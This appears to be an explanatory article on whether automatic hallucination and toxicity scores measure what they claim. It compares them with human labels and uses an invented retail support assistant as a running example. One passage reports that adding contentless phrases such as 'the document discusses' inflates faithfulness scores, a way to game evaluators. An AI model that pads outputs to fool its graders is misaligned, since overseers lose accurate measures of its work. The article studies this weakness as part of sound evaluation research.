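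The most important evidence for a proxy is predictive validity, which is whether its scores predict something outside the test. Cronbach and Meehl observe that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may predict something the employer does care about. The retailer could likewise accept an odd score if it predicted complaints or failed conversations. In the example, though, the correlation between the faithfulness flags and failures of any kind is only 0.09.

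Jacobs and Wallach describe a flawed proxy used in American healthcare. Programs offering extra help to patients with complex needs selected them by predicted cost of care, using cost as a proxy for need. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black and white patients with similar past needs had very different past costs. In one model that researchers analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Predicting cost more accurately would not have solved this, because cost did not reliably reflect need.

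Consequential validity covers what happens when people act on the measurements. Wallach and colleagues point out that a system that suppresses demeaning text might also block advice to members of the demeaned groups who want to write about their own lives. If the retailer blocked every reply with a toxicity flag, it would lose two acceptable replies and keep all eight dismissive ones.

Wallach and colleagues say that agreement with a labelled dataset, which some teams will consider enough, tests a score's validity in only one narrow sense. They also say that a team has to check validity again whenever it uses an instrument in a new context.

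### How a proxy breaks

Neither score measures most of the kinds of failure the assistant produces. Even a perfect faithfulness score and a perfect detector of dismissive replies would together catch only 20 of the 100 failures. Using a better model to compute the scores would not raise that limit, because it comes from the product's mix of failures.

The score misses the 40 outdated answers for a different reason, because it checks the claim about the returns period against the wrong document. If the team gave it the retailer's current policy and it caught three-quarters of these failures too, it would find another 30, raising its share of all failures from 9% to 39%. A perfectly accurate score that still relied on the old page would catch only 12%. The score can miss the wrong-order failures for a similar reason, since the delivery date matches the order record that the assistant looked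 up.

Some failures can't be recognized from the reply alone. An offer of another help article looks helpful unless the reader knows that the customer has just asked for a person. Many dismissive replies also look helpful out of context. In the example, 33 failures depend on what the customer said earlier, so a score based only on the reply, like Perspective's, has little chance of detecting them.

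A score also stops being informative when nearly every conversation gets the same result. If dismissive replies rose from eight to 30 next month, 998 of 1,000 conversations could still pass the toxicity check. A quantity that doesn't vary can't correlate with anything, and at least one real product has reached this point with its faithfulness ratings. Cronbach and Meehl suggest comparing groups that ought to differ. A scale of attitudes to the church, for example, should separate churchgoers from other people. The retailer can likewise compare the average score of its failed conversations with that of its acceptable ones. Little variation may also mean that the product rarely has this problem any more, in which case the score can stay in place to detect the problem if it returns.

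Counting flags also ignores severity. The faithfulness score misses three unsupported statements, and its true positive rate is 75% whether those three concern washing instructions or promises of refunds that the retailer must honour. Müller and colleagues similarly point out that a doubtful claim the user notices and ignores gets the same label as a confident one the user acts on. Their questionnaire measures how reliable the output seems to users, and they tried it with 193 people who had been prompting chatbots in ways meant to provoke hallucinations. On a scale from −1 to 1, participants rated factual accuracy at 0.34 but freedom from deceptive presentation at only 0.09. These ratings measure trust, and nobody has yet compared the questionnaire with actual error rates.

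Finally, a score that works for one group of users may not work for another. Adcock and Collier cite a study of political participation in five countries. Party membership meant roughly the same thing in four of them but something different in the United States, so the researchers counted involvement in election campaigns there instead. The retailer could have this problem within a year. If questions about returns doubled after Christmas, outdated answers might rise from 40 to 80 while faithfulness flags hardly changed. If the retailer then began selling other companies' goods, with terms spread over several pages, false alarms might double from 30 to 60 without any more failures.

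A proxy can also break because a team works to improve it, which a later section covers.

### When a generic score is a good proxy

Now suppose a product summarises insurance claim files for the staff who decide the claims. Of 1,000 summaries, 100 fail, 80 because they contain something the file doesn't support and 20 for other reasons, such as leaving out an important letter. The team's faithfulness score is exactly as accurate as the retailer's. It catches 75% of unsupported statements, misses the other kinds of failure and flags 30 of the 900 acceptable summaries.

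| | Support assistant | Claim-file summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 outputs | 100 | 100 |
| Failures from unsupported statements | 12 | 80 |
| Share of all failures caught | 9% | 60% |
| Share of flags that are failures | 23% | 67% |
| Failure rate among outputs that pass | 9.5% | 4.4% |
| Failures left after halving unsupported statements | 94 | 60 |

The score is much more useful here because unsupported statements cause most of the failures. It also checks summaries against the same file the staff rely on, so a faithful summary of a mistaken letter is still a good summary. Judging support requires only the file and the summary, since there is no earlier conversation to consider. Failures are also common enough for the score to vary from week to week. The team would still need to count serious errors separately, and to test the score again if the files changed, for example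 from car accidents to medical claims.

A score might also work as a proxy for failures it doesn't detect, if they share a cause with the failures it does detect. Suppose a fault in the retailer's search step sometimes brings up irrelevant pages, and the assistant then invents details and fails to notice requests to speak to a person. Unsupported statements and missed handovers would rise and fall together, and the faithfulness score could warn of both. The retailer can't rule this out from the 1,000 conversations, because two rates can move together from week to week even if the failures occur in different conversations. It would have to compare the number of flags each week with the number of failures staff find.

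Even a strong link like this may not last. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a proposal to count the evidence for an older test as evidence for a new one once the new test predicts the older one's scores. They accept this only if the two correlate so closely that almost everything either test reliably measures is also measured by the other. If the retailer repaired its search step, unsupported statements might become rare while the assistant kept missing handovers for some other reason. The score would then improve but no longer be a useful warning of missed handovers.

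An automated score can sometimes be a better measure than human judgement. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first judged temperature by touch, and trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. The thermometer then proved more consistent, and touch no longer mattered as the standard. A faithfulness score could likewise become better than a tired reviewer at finding an unsupported sentence in a 90-page claim file. When the score and the reviewer disagree, the team should check the file before deciding which is wrong.

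## Hallucination scores tested against human labels

In both invented examples, the faithfulness score caught 75% of unsupported statements and raised few false alarms. Researchers have tested real scores on collections of replies that were already labeled, usually by people. LLM judges tend to match the labels best, and some recent ones agree with a person about as often as two people agree with each other. But most scores do far better on some collections than on others, which an average across collections doesn't show.

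### Six kinds of metric on the same replies

Kulkarni and colleagues used four datasets, two of which came with labelled replies. In Begin, four older language models replied in conversations about a supplied passage, and annotators marked the replies as faithful or unfaithful. HaluEval contains correct responses and hallucinated ones generated by ChatGPT, so its labels depend largely on how each response was made.

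The table shows how well six metrics agreed with the labels. Critic and the GPT-4 judge give yes-or-no verdicts, so the table reports their weighted F1 scores, which account for both missed hallucinations and false alarms. The other four give continuous scores, so it reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a score ranks replies across all thresholds. Higher is better on both measures and guessing gets roughly 0.5, but the two measures are not directly comparable.

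| Labelled replies | Critic (F1) | GPT-4 judge (F1) | UniEval consistency | Knowledge-BERTScore | Q² | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin: CMU-DoG | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Begin: Topical-Chat | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Begin: Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| HaluEval: conversations | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
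| HaluEval: questions | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Critic, an entailment classifier trained on conversations, scores 0.83 on the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations and 0.49 on HaluEval's, which is no better than guessing. It flagged 8,686 of the 10,000 HaluEval replies as hallucinated, although only about half were. Both datasets consist of conversations based on supplied knowledge, so a team could easily have expected Critic to perform similarly on both.

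The GPT-4 judge was the most dependable. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap version, and its lowest weighted F1 was 0.66. For Begin, Kulkarni and colleagues adapted its prompt from a ready-made factuality template in Autoevals, an open software library, so the result applies fairly directly to off-the-shelf scores. Q² beat the judge on HaluEval's questions, with a weighted F1 of 0.87 against 0.66, but scored only 0.40 against the judge's 0.84 on the CMU-DoG conversations.

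Some metrics in the table got respectable scores on CMU-DoG by flagging almost every reply, since about 83% of the replies are hallucinated. UniEval's off-the-shelf consistency evaluator flagged 2,949 of the 2,950 replies and got a weighted F1 of 0.75, close to Critic's 0.77. Its true positive rate was about 100% and its true negative rate about 0%, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. Knowledge-BERTScore flagged all but three of the same replies. The ensemble, a statistical combination of the other five metrics, flagged all but one, even though its overall average is the second best in the table. Anyone using such a score in a working product would notice within minutes that it flags nearly everything, but the problem is easy to miss in a published average.

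The metrics also agreed poorly with each other. On Begin, the consistency evaluator's scores had a moderate negative correlation with the GPT-4 judge's, so replies that one rated better tended to get worse ratings from the other.

In a test separate from the comparison with human labels, Kulkarni and colleagues scored new answers from the study's 37 models to the other two datasets, TruthfulQA and FaithDial, to see whether bigger models did better. Only the GPT-4 judge's scores improved consistently with model size. That fits the usual assumption that bigger models hallucinate less, but nobody labelled those answers, so this result is weaker evidence than the table.

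### Similar averages, different mistakes

Godbole and Jia tested five evaluators on LLM-AggreFact's 11 datasets, splitting one into four to make 14. The evaluators were OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo and three smaller open models from the MiniCheck series, which specialises in this task. The best two on the leaderboard were Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, with an average balanced accuracy of 77.4%, and GPT-4 Turbo, with 76.2%.

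On five of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of the two evaluators were flagged by both. Engineers who read the flagged replies to decide what to repair would therefore see quite different problems depending on which evaluator they installed.

The two evaluators also leaned in opposite directions on ExpertQA, a set of long answers from GPT-4 and Bing Chat. Godbole and Jia count a supported claim as the positive case, so their "true positive rate" is the share of supported claims that an evaluator passes. With an unsupported claim as the positive case instead, the results are:

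| ExpertQA | GPT-4 Turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged (true positive rate) | 53% | 67% |
| Supported claims left unflagged (true negative rate) | 68% | 53% |
| Balanced accuracy | 61% | 60% |

GPT-4 Turbo missed nearly half of the unsupported claims, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B wrongly flagged nearly half of the supported ones. Their balanced accuracy is almost the same, so teams can't use it to choose between them. A team summarising insurance files would probably prefer Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's false alarms, but a team that blocks every flagged reply might prefer GPT-4 Turbo's misses.

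### Wrong error rates and wrong rankings

Most dashboards show a rate, such as the share of replies with an unsupported claim. If misses and false alarms cancel out, the rate can be right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Godbole and Jia checked this by comparing each evaluator's estimated rate with the rate from human labels.

In TofuEval-MediaSum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, people found an unsupported claim in 49.0% of one system's summaries. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 19.2% of the summaries and MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged 78.8%. The first rate is 29.8 percentage points too low and the second is 29.8 points too high, although the two evaluators have almost the same balanced accuracy on this dataset (68.5% and 68.8%). The errors are smaller for individual claims. People found 19.2% of the system's claims unsupported, while GPT-4 Turbo flagged 6.3% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged 31.4%.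 The errors are larger for whole summaries because a summary fails if even one of its claims is flagged.

Errors are larger on other datasets. When GPT-4 wrote texts from Yelp business data, people found unsupported claims in 5.8% of them, but MiniCheck-FlanT5 flagged 72.3%.

False alarms are most harmful when real failures are rare. In answers to questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, people judged 3.6% of Llama 2 70B's claims unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 21.0%, so more than four in five of its flags must have been false alarms. It overestimated the rate here but underestimated it on the dialogue summaries, so a team can't assume that an evaluator always errs in the same direction. Godbole and Jia found that using labelled examples to adjust the threshold reduced such errors.

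A score that is too high or too low overall could still be useful if it ranked products or versions correctly. Godbole and Jia checked whether human labels showed a statistically significant difference between the systems in each pair, and whether the evaluator's verdicts led to the same conclusion. On average, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong for 26% of pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B for 20%.

In nearly all these mistakes, the metric either found a difference where the labels showed none or missed a real one. Godbole and Jia report no reversals, in which the significantly worse system scored significantly better, but their detailed results contain one, by MiniCheck-RoBERTa on the MS MARCO answers. A system that scores much better than another is therefore unlikely to be the worse one, but a small improvement in score may not be real.

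On the dialogue summaries, the human labels showed no significant difference between any two of the six systems in their share of unsupported claims, but GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts showed five. GPT-4 Turbo estimated one system's rate at 6.3% and the other five at between 11% and 13%, when the true rates were all between 18% and 21%. It had missed more of the first system's errors, which made that system look much better than the others. A retailer comparing two versions of its assistant could be misled in the same way if one version's errors were harder to spot.

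These evaluators are now old, and the GPT-4 Turbo version dates from January 2024. Better judges should make fewer mistakes of every kind, but judges with similar averages can still make different mistakes, and more recent judges also differ in strictness.

### Copied wording and harmless edits

The results are uneven partly because evaluators rely heavily on shared wording. For each claim, Godbole and Jia calculated the share of its two-word sequences that also appear in the document, then sorted the claims into five groups from least to most copied. Evaluators more often missed an unsupported claim if it shared most of its wording with the document. For summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims in the most-copied group. They also tended to flag supported claims that were worded differently from the document.

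This is a problem for a support assistant, because its most damaging mistakes may be small. Suppose a help page says "Refunds to the original card take ten working days" and the assistant changes "ten" to "two". Nearly all the wording still matches, so the evaluator is more likely to pass the reply. If the assistant correctly tells a customer "You should have your money back in about a fortnight", the evaluator is more likely to flag the reply because it shares almost no wording with the page. The team may therefore see more false alarms as the assistant gets better at explaining policies in plain language.

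Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether someone could exploit such habits deliberately. For each metric, they collected two-word phrases common in the top-scoring fifth of summaries. They then added phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", to other summaries. These phrases can't make a summary more accurate, so any rise in its score is an error. Godbole and Jia describe the result as evidence that people can game evaluators with edits that leave the meaning unchanged. A team could do the same by accident, for instance by telling its assistant to begin every reply with "According to our help pages".

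An ordinary change to the instructions can change a hallucination score. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) generated three answers to each of 50 questions from the same retrieved text and scored them with Ragas faithfulness, using GPT-5.1 as the evaluator. Answers limited to one short sentence averaged 0.82, answers with no length instruction averaged 0.86, and detailed answers averaged 0.64. Some of the drop for detailed answers may reflect a real decline in faithfulness, since a model asked for detail has more opportunity to add things the documents don't contain.

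Longer answers can also score higher. In another comparison, Levy and colleagues replaced an instruction to answer in one concise sentence with one to cite the supporting passage for each claim. Average faithfulness on the same questions rose from 0.61 to 0.77. If the retailer rewrote its assistant's instructions and saw a similar jump, its staff would have to read the replies to find out whether the answers were better or just had more citations.

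### When one score is the yardstick for another

Testing a hallucination detector requires answers labelled as right or wrong. Paying people to label thousands of answers is expensive, so researchers often use another automatic score to label them. A common rule counts an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L overlap with a reference answer is below 0.3.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests that rule on 200 answers that the open model Mistral gave to real Google search questions. Three annotators judged each answer. ROUGE caught 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers it marked as wrong were wrong. A GPT-4o mini judge also caught 96%, and for the judge, that second figure was 74%. The sample was chosen to include many cases on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers.

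ROUGE raises so many false alarms partly because it penalises length. The reference answers are short, so a correct answer that fills a paragraph has little overlap with them. Answers longer than 100 tokens consistently scored below the 0.3 threshold, whether they were right or wrong.

The detectors' measured performance depended on how the answers were labeled. The study uses AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On Mistral's answers to the search questions, perplexity, a simple detector based on how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, had an AUROC of 0.85 with labels from ROUGE and 0.58 with labels from GPT-4o mini. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, which is the difference as a share of the lower figure; as a share of the original figure,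 it is 31%.

Semantic entropy's performance declined less under the new labels. Its average fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral and hardly changed for Llama. A few detectors improved. GPT-4o mini, not people, supplied the new labels, so the new figures include its mistakes.

The same study found that answer length alone is a surprisingly good detector. The average length of several answers to a question had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers in these datasets tend to be longer, so a detector can score well by responding to length. Such a detector would not help a retailer whose assistant gives the wrong returns period in a short answer. A team considering a detector should ask where the labels behind its published AUROC came from and whether anyone compared it with a word count.

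### Detectors that use a model's internal state

Geometric detectors use patterns in the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens, such as how widely spread those lists are, rather than the meaning of the reply. They need no documents or second model, so they take little compute, but the team must have access to the model's internals.

In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested three such statistics on questions with numerical answers about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word appears. They filled in a template with right and wrong answers and ran the text through a version of Llama. Because they had inserted the errors themselves, they needed no human labels.

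Two statistics based on the spread of the representations did best at detecting the largest multiplication errors, with an AUROC of 0.92. A third, based on how much each token attends to itself, did best on history and counting, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.65. When Yeats and colleagues mixed the subjects, no statistic had an AUROC above 0.60. Typical values differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers within a subject, so a single threshold could not work for all three.

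They largely solved this by comparing each answer with altered versions, such as the same number plus or minus 1, 2 or 5. With that correction, the best AUROC on the mixed questions was 0.96, even for small errors. The method requires software to find the answer in the reply and produce sensible alternatives, which is easy for a sum but harder for advice about a faulty zip.

The statistics also responded to different faults. One of the spread measures almost perfectly detected replies that contradicted themselves. The other two statistics gave those replies safer scores than correct ones, with AUROCs of 0.08 or less. These are artificial examples from a single small model, but they show that a detector's measured performance can depend heavily on which fault its developers tested.

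### The case for LLM judges

Most of the comparisons favour LLM judges. GPT-4o mini had the best average in Kulkarni and colleagues' study, and in *The Illusion of Progress* it agreed with the human annotators much more closely than ROUGE did. In Godbole and Jia's study, however, a specialised model with seven billion parameters did as well as GPT-4 Turbo.

Ragas, which checks answers claim by claim, also did well on its makers' own test set, WikiEval. *RAGXplain* (Cohen, Houri and colleagues, 2026) cites its agreement with human annotators on that set as 0.95 for faithfulness, 0.78 for answer relevance and 0.70 for the relevance of the retrieved text. In that test, annotators chose the more faithful of two answers to a question about a Wikipedia page. A product team needs to decide whether a single reply is good enough, which is usually harder than choosing between two.

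Cohen and colleagues at Wix, a website-building company, ran a check that comes closer to a real product. Two trained annotators rated 100 answers to complex how-to questions from a company dataset, 50 each, and the team compared their ratings with those of a GPT-5 mini judge. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.88 for whether an answer stuck to the retrieved text and 0.65 for whether it addressed the question. The annotators used the judge's own prompts as their instructions, so the result shows that the judge applied those definitions much as a person would, but not whether Wix's customers would have judged the answers the same way.

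*HALP* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, reports the highest agreement. Its GPT-4 judge matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples.

More recent judges also do well. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) checks claims in AI-generated search answers. Its two annotators agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled. They then labelled about 100 claims each for comparison with the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator on 90.2% of claims and with the other on 95.0%. It flagged all 46 claims that the second annotator labelled unsupported.

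OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with the second annotator on 94.1% of claims but with the first on only 82.4%. It flagged 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. How strictly to apply that rule is partly a policy decision. If the documents say that most refunds arrive within ten days and the assistant says that refunds arrive within ten days, the product team has to decide whether that is an error.

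Gemini classified about half the claims in each sample as unsupported. Each judge raised between three and five false alarms on the 55 claims that the second annotator labeled supported. Suppose a product makes 1,000 claims, of which only 10 are unsupported. At those rates, a judge that caught all 10 would also raise between 54 and 90 false alarms. Reviewers could still find the judge very useful, because they would have at most 100 claims to read instead of 1,000. But the share of claims it flagged, 6% to 10%, would greatly overestimate the true hallucination rate of 1%.

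In September 2026, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* compared Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as judges of faithfulness. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human labels, both on the examples used to develop the prompt and on 108 held-out ones, but it cost too much to run on the full dataset. The researchers had revised the prompt repeatedly until DeepSeek's verdicts came close to the human labels. The results therefore apply to a judge fitted to its task, and a team that uses a default prompt may see less agreement with human labels.

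Strong judges can also disagree with each other. Levy and colleagues had two annotators check their GPT-5.1 faithfulness score and concluded that it was valid. But when Claude Opus 4.7 scored 220 answers using the same instructions, its scores correlated with GPT-5.1's at only 0.44. On a smaller sample, 66% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores were within 0.1 of GPT-5.1's.

Because the two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.44, they can't both have a correlation above about 0.85 with any one set of human labels for those answers. If two scores each have a correlation of *r* with the same labels, their correlation with each other must be at least 2*r*² − 1, which is 0.62 when *r* is 0.90. Levy and colleagues likewise treat the exact values as approximate. They rely on the order in which the score ranks their main configurations, which stayed the same with a different judge.

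A score may also disagree with a human label because the label is wrong. Godbole and Jia acknowledge that their human labels may contain errors, and suggest using a strong evaluator to find labels to recheck. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) uses a similar procedure, in which GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash quote the words in a summary that they flag as unsupported and explain why, and people then make the final judgment. This should help annotators notice errors they would otherwise miss, but a confident explanation could also persuade them to accept a wrong verdict.

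### What labelled datasets leave open about a product

The accuracy of a faithfulness score can vary widely between datasets, so published results give only a rough idea of how well it will work on a retailer's own conversations. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had a balanced accuracy of 89.5% on Reveal, a collection of model-written reasoning, and 60.0% on ExpertQA. Its average of about 77% is more than 10 points away from both results.

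In the retailer's 1,000 conversations, 12 contained an unsupported statement. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the evaluator gives one verdict per conversation:

| If the evaluator performs as it did on | Unsupported statements caught, of 12 | False alarms, of 988 | Conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 10 | 59 | 7% |
| ExpertQA | 8 | 462 | 47% |

In the first case, the evaluator would be useful to reviewers. In the second, it would flag nearly half of all conversations and still miss a third of the unsupported statements. The retailer's help pages and customers' questions don't closely resemble either dataset, and the published results don't show which row to expect. Godbole and Jia therefore urge users to check an evaluator's judgments against human ones whenever they apply it to a new subject or system.

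The replies in these datasets may also differ from those of a current product. The replies in Begin come from models such as GPT-2 and T5, which made cruder mistakes than current models. LLM-AggreFact usually tests one sentence at a time against an already selected document. A support conversation may run to 20 messages, and the assistant may fail because it fetched the wrong page or misunderstood which order the customer meant.

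The labels also don't cover most of what goes wrong for the retailer's customers. Annotators are asked whether a passage supports a reply, so they have no reason to record that the customer wanted to talk to a person or that the tone was dismissive. They would also mark the 60-day answer as faithful, and a score that passed it would count as matching the human label.

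## Toxicity scores tested against human labels

Researchers often cited lower Perspective scores as evidence that they had made a language model less toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared these scores with human ratings. The averages fell together, but once a model produced little toxic language, Perspective became a poor guide to how people rated individual texts.

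### Detoxified models, rated by people

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tried to detoxify a 1.4-billion-parameter model in three ways. They removed toxic documents from its training text using Perspective, rejected toxic drafts using a separate classifier, and steered the model's internal calculations away from toxic language as it wrote. They then gave each version the half-sentences that Gehman and colleagues had collected from the web. The table shows toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

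| Version of the model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Strictest filter on training text | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Filter on drafts | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Both filters | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Forty-nine annotators rated 300 continuations from each version of the model, and at least three people read each text. Welbl and colleagues included extra high-scoring texts, which would otherwise have been too rare to study, and reweighted the averages to correct for this. Versions with lower average Perspective scores nearly always had lower average human toxicity ratings too. People were also more likely to call a text from the original model toxic if it had a higher Perspective score.

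The individual scores became much less reliable after detoxification. People rated far fewer of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 as toxic than would be expected from the scores. After the strongest interventions, most of these texts were false alarms, and many mentioned an identity. In the version with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

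Both results can be true because false alarms remain when toxic text disappears. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 80 of them and 18 harmless texts. If detoxification leaves only five toxic texts, it flags four of them and about 20 harmless ones. The drop from 98 flags to about 24 correctly reflects a fall in toxicity, but five in six of the remaining flags are wrong. A team that kept reducing these flags would mostly be removing harmless text. Welbl and colleagues likewise doubted that further reductions in the scores would mean less toxicity to human readers.

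The detoxified models also got worse at modelling some groups' language. Welbl and colleagues measured this with loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. The original model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering the training text raised it more for the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups they compared, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss also rose more for tweets in African-American English, where it was already higher, than for tweets in the English associated with white Americans.

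Perspective's scores were misleading for this dialect too. By those scores, the strictly filtered model had a toxicity probability of 0.22 after tweets in African-American English and 0.14 after tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters gave its continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, with margins of error too wide to show any difference. A team with only the Perspective figures would have concluded that the model was ruder to Black users.

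### Words, dialects and languages that Perspective misreads

By 2026, Hartmann and colleagues had found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to study online discussion in 50. Only 18 were critiques of the tool.

One of the weakest results comes from Gervais and colleagues, who compared Perspective's scores with human codes for incivility in congressional tweets. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33, which a tool would get if it caught a third of the uncivil tweets and a third of its flags were correct. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues also found Perspective inadequate for measuring incivility in news (*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*).

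These results show that a toxicity score may reveal little about incivility, even though the two are closely related. They don't show that Perspective measures toxicity badly, because it was built to detect something slightly different from incivility. The retailer's dismissive replies are probably closer to incivility than to the insults and threats in comment sections.

Perspective also produces both false positives and false negatives when scoring hateful language. Hartmann and colleagues report that it over-flags African-American English, content about LGBTQ people, and slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. Early versions rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Other tests found that it labels replies condemning hate as hateful and misses implicit hate, which readers need some background knowledge to recognise. Hartmann and colleagues think these errors suggest that Perspective relies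 on surface features such as identity words and markers of dialect. Nobody outside Jigsaw can establish the cause, because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were.

Scores are not comparable between languages either. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, Perspective scored an abusive word at 0.10 in Hindi and the same insult at 0.97 in English. By contrast, *Toxic Bias* (2023) reports that Perspective wrongly scores German text as more toxic, and notes that many researchers have used the tool to compare countries. If the retailer ran the same assistant in all three languages, the German version could look the rudest and the Hindi version the politest even if all three were equally polite.

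A small experiment suggests that users would often rather see what a toxicity filter hides. In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) had volunteers chat about identity with a language model whose replies passed through a Perspective filter. In one condition, the program told users when it had held back a reply scoring between 0.35 and 0.7 and asked whether they wanted to see it. They said yes every time. They then chose to loosen the filter for similar replies in 68% of cases, declined in 15%, and put off the decision in the rest.

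The 27 people in the analysis were Google DeepMind staff recruited from groups interested in responsible AI, and the researchers set the lower threshold at 0.35 so that the filter would act often. The result is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary filter annoys customers. The study is still one of the few tests in which the chatbot's user, rather than a hired annotator, judged the blocked reply.

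### Scores that change while the text stays the same

Perspective's model changed several times, often without notice. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring Gehman and colleagues' prompts in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic in 2020 no longer did, while only 232 newly counted as toxic. The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, but its counts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%.

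The fall on ordinary text might be smaller. Gehman and colleagues chose their sentences by score, so the high-scoring group probably included many that the old model had overrated. Pozzobon and colleagues did not ask people to label the prompts, and the newer scores may well be more accurate. But a retailer that used Perspective throughout those years could have seen its toxicity rate drop sharply even if its assistant's replies had not changed.

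Rankings also changed in HELM, a public comparison of language models that had scored 37 models for toxicity as each one joined over about six months. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved outputs together, the share of outputs scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed the same, but it fell three places because the models around it moved.

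Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model joins a comparison. If those scores have changed, the older results need rescoring too. Once Perspective closes, it will be impossible to rescore results that rely on it, although Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts as a record.

LLM judges can change in the same way. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to enforce the rules of 95 Reddit communities and compared its decisions with the human moderators' decisions. In the median community, the March 2023 version caught 63% of the comments that moderators had removed. The June version caught 40% with the same prompts and comments, though a larger share of its flags were correct.

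### LLM judges against Perspective

Kumar and colleagues also compared language models with Perspective, using 10,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, half of them toxic. Five people had rated each comment.

| Tool and threshold | Toxic comments caught | Flags that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, 0.5 | 61% | 68% | 0.64 |
| Perspective, 0.7 | 27% | 76% | 0.40 |
| Perspective, 0.9 | 5% | 92% | 0.10 |
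| GPT-3.5, 7 out of 10 | 81% | 70% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4, 5 out of 10 | 78% | 71% | 0.75 |

The language models did better, but the threshold mattered more than the choice of tool. At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective missed nearly three-quarters of the toxic comments here. Hartmann and colleagues mention that researchers have used this threshold, often without reporting it. The prompt mattered just as much as the threshold. When Kumar and colleagues removed the definition of toxicity from GPT-3.5's prompt and tested it on 1,000 comments, the share of toxic comments the model caught fell from 84% to about 13%.

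They also read 100 of GPT-4's false alarms and 100 of its misses. Bad language accounted for 34% of the false alarms, including cases where the tone was neutral or friendly. In another 28%, the reviewers agreed with GPT-4 rather than the original raters. Among the misses, 45% were attacks that GPT-4 failed to recognise and 23% involved sarcasm or humour.

Results on balanced test sets don't carry over to live traffic. In the Reddit test, moderators had removed 83% of the comments GPT-3.5 flagged when half the comments in the set were removed ones. On live comments, of which moderators removed about 2%, they had removed 6.2% of those it flagged. The true share of correct flags is probably higher, because moderators don't see every comment. In earlier research with a different tool, moderators said they would have removed 95% of the flagged comments that were still online.

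More recent tests also favour language models. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, studied programs that rewrite toxic sentences politely. Native speakers of nine languages judged whether the original or the rewrite was more toxic. In every language except English, a standard toxicity classifier matched their judgements more closely when it also used the original sentence and a human rewrite, instead of scoring the new sentence alone. Even then, it beat the ready-made LLM judges only in Chinese. GPT-4.1 mini did well in every language, and a small Llama model trained on the human labels did best in five.

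Three studies from 2026 show how closely LLM judges can match people:

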